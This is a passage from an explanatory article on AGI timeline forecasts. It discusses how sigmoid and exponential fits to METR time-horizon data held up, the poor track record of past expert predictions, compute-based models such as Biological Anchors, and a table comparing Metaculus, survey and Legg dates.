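The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out. Reasoning was projected to reach its own inflection point in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens unless another breakthrough of the same size occurs.

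Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about products of sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum after the last. In between, the growth rate roughly equals the number of technologies that have not yet peaked. With four technologies it falls from about 4 to 3 to 2 to 1, so progress can look exponential for a long time while it slows. The growth rate can only fall in this simplified version, but METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024. That would require a technology that was missing at the start, like the reasoning term in the fitted model.

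Later models have exceeded the ceiling of the single sigmoid. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which here was about the hour and a half METR had measured for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The ceiling was therefore a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, five days after the newest model in the data. METR evaluated it in December and found a horizon of nearly five hours, which Sarma and colleagues note was above even the exponential trend. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, almost four times the ceiling. METR revised its scale in January, but the revision raised the figure for Opus 4.5 by only about half an hour, so it cannot explain the difference.

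The two-part model is harder to judge. It also underestimated progress in the first months of 2026. METR's figure for the newest model in the data was a horizon of about 2.7 hours in November 2025. If that doubled every seven months, it would reach between five and six hours by July, but Opus 4.6 had passed that by February. The two-part model predicted a plateau after July, and by then the leading models were at the top of what METR can measure. Results level off at a test's upper limit even if capability keeps rising, so a flat line in METR's data would not confirm the prediction. The ECI has no such limit yet, and its record score kept rising at about its usual pace until September 2026.

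Ge and colleagues did not present their curve as a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Although their curve failed, they were right that past data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. A close fit to past horizons is therefore a poor reason for confidence in either curve.

### Forecasts that nobody has scored

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the whole field in early 2026. Language models wrote most of the text, and the RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers see the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic problem. AGI is a single event that has not happened, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it, and good results on short, precise questions may not carry over to it. AI researchers and superforecasters each lack the other's expertise, and there is no evidence on how to weigh their forecasts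 against each other.

Older forecasts have a poor record. In an analysis of 95 predictions cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. There were also signs that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they make the forecast. Legg is an exception, since his average date was 19 years away in 2009 and is two years away now.

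Forecasting models based on computing power have a different weakness, which is that only a few people build them and hardly anyone checks them independently. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report based its forecast on the computing power of the human brain and reached a median of about 2050. Analyses that put newer trends into such models get dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, so the report's threshold is uncertain in the same way as the Direct Approach's assumption about how discerning the expert reader is.

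Forecasts can also change what they predict. Chip makers treated Moore's Law, originally an observation about the past, as a schedule to meet. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon attract money and talent, which may make it arrive sooner. Legg co-founded DeepMind the year after his blog post, so he has been trying to build AGI for most of the time since he made his forecast.

Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as weak evidence and the general shift towards earlier dates as strong evidence, because surveys, prediction platforms and computing models have all moved in that direction. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters see the same model releases and read each other's work. Sarma and colleagues also warn that such communities can make correlated errors. A better check would be to forecast intermediate results that can be scored on a known date, as Ho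 and colleagues did when they used the ECI's older data to predict the following year.

### Two questions on one platform

Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, has two questions about when AGI will arrive. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a short list of tests, including a mathematics exam and an old video game. For the harder question, it must also hold a long conversation with judges who try to identify it as a machine, and assemble a model car. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

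The two dates do not always move together. Five months earlier, the periodical *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gave them as February 2028 and July 2033. Over those five months, the forecast for the easier milestone moved half a year later and the forecast for the harder one moved nine months earlier, although both groups of forecasters had seen the same models released.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 with a much more demanding definition. An AGI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. These and the other dates in this section compare as follows:

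| Source | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 2028 |
| Legg | Full AGI | 2031–2034 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Transformative AI | 2036 |
| Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | 2047, if before 2100 |
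| Institute's experts, 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The experts' median chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 was 80%. The Institute's figures assume that this happens, so they give an earlier date than an unconditional forecast would. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and it reaches 50% later.

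Different people answered the two questions, so definitions don't account for all of the 18 years between October 2032 and 2050. Comparing answers within one group better isolates the effect of the definition. On Metaculus, the harder definition adds about four years. In the survey of AI researchers, changing "every task" to "full automation of labour" adds 69 years, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Part of that gap must come from the wording, or from what people imagine when they hear "labour".

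*Futures of Intelligence* also cites a retrospective analysis which found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. This is a reason to make the later forecast dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. A forecaster who expected a benchmark score in 2027 and saw it in 2025 was wrong about the growth rate, but may still be right about how far that benchmark is from the work of a 90th-percentile professional.
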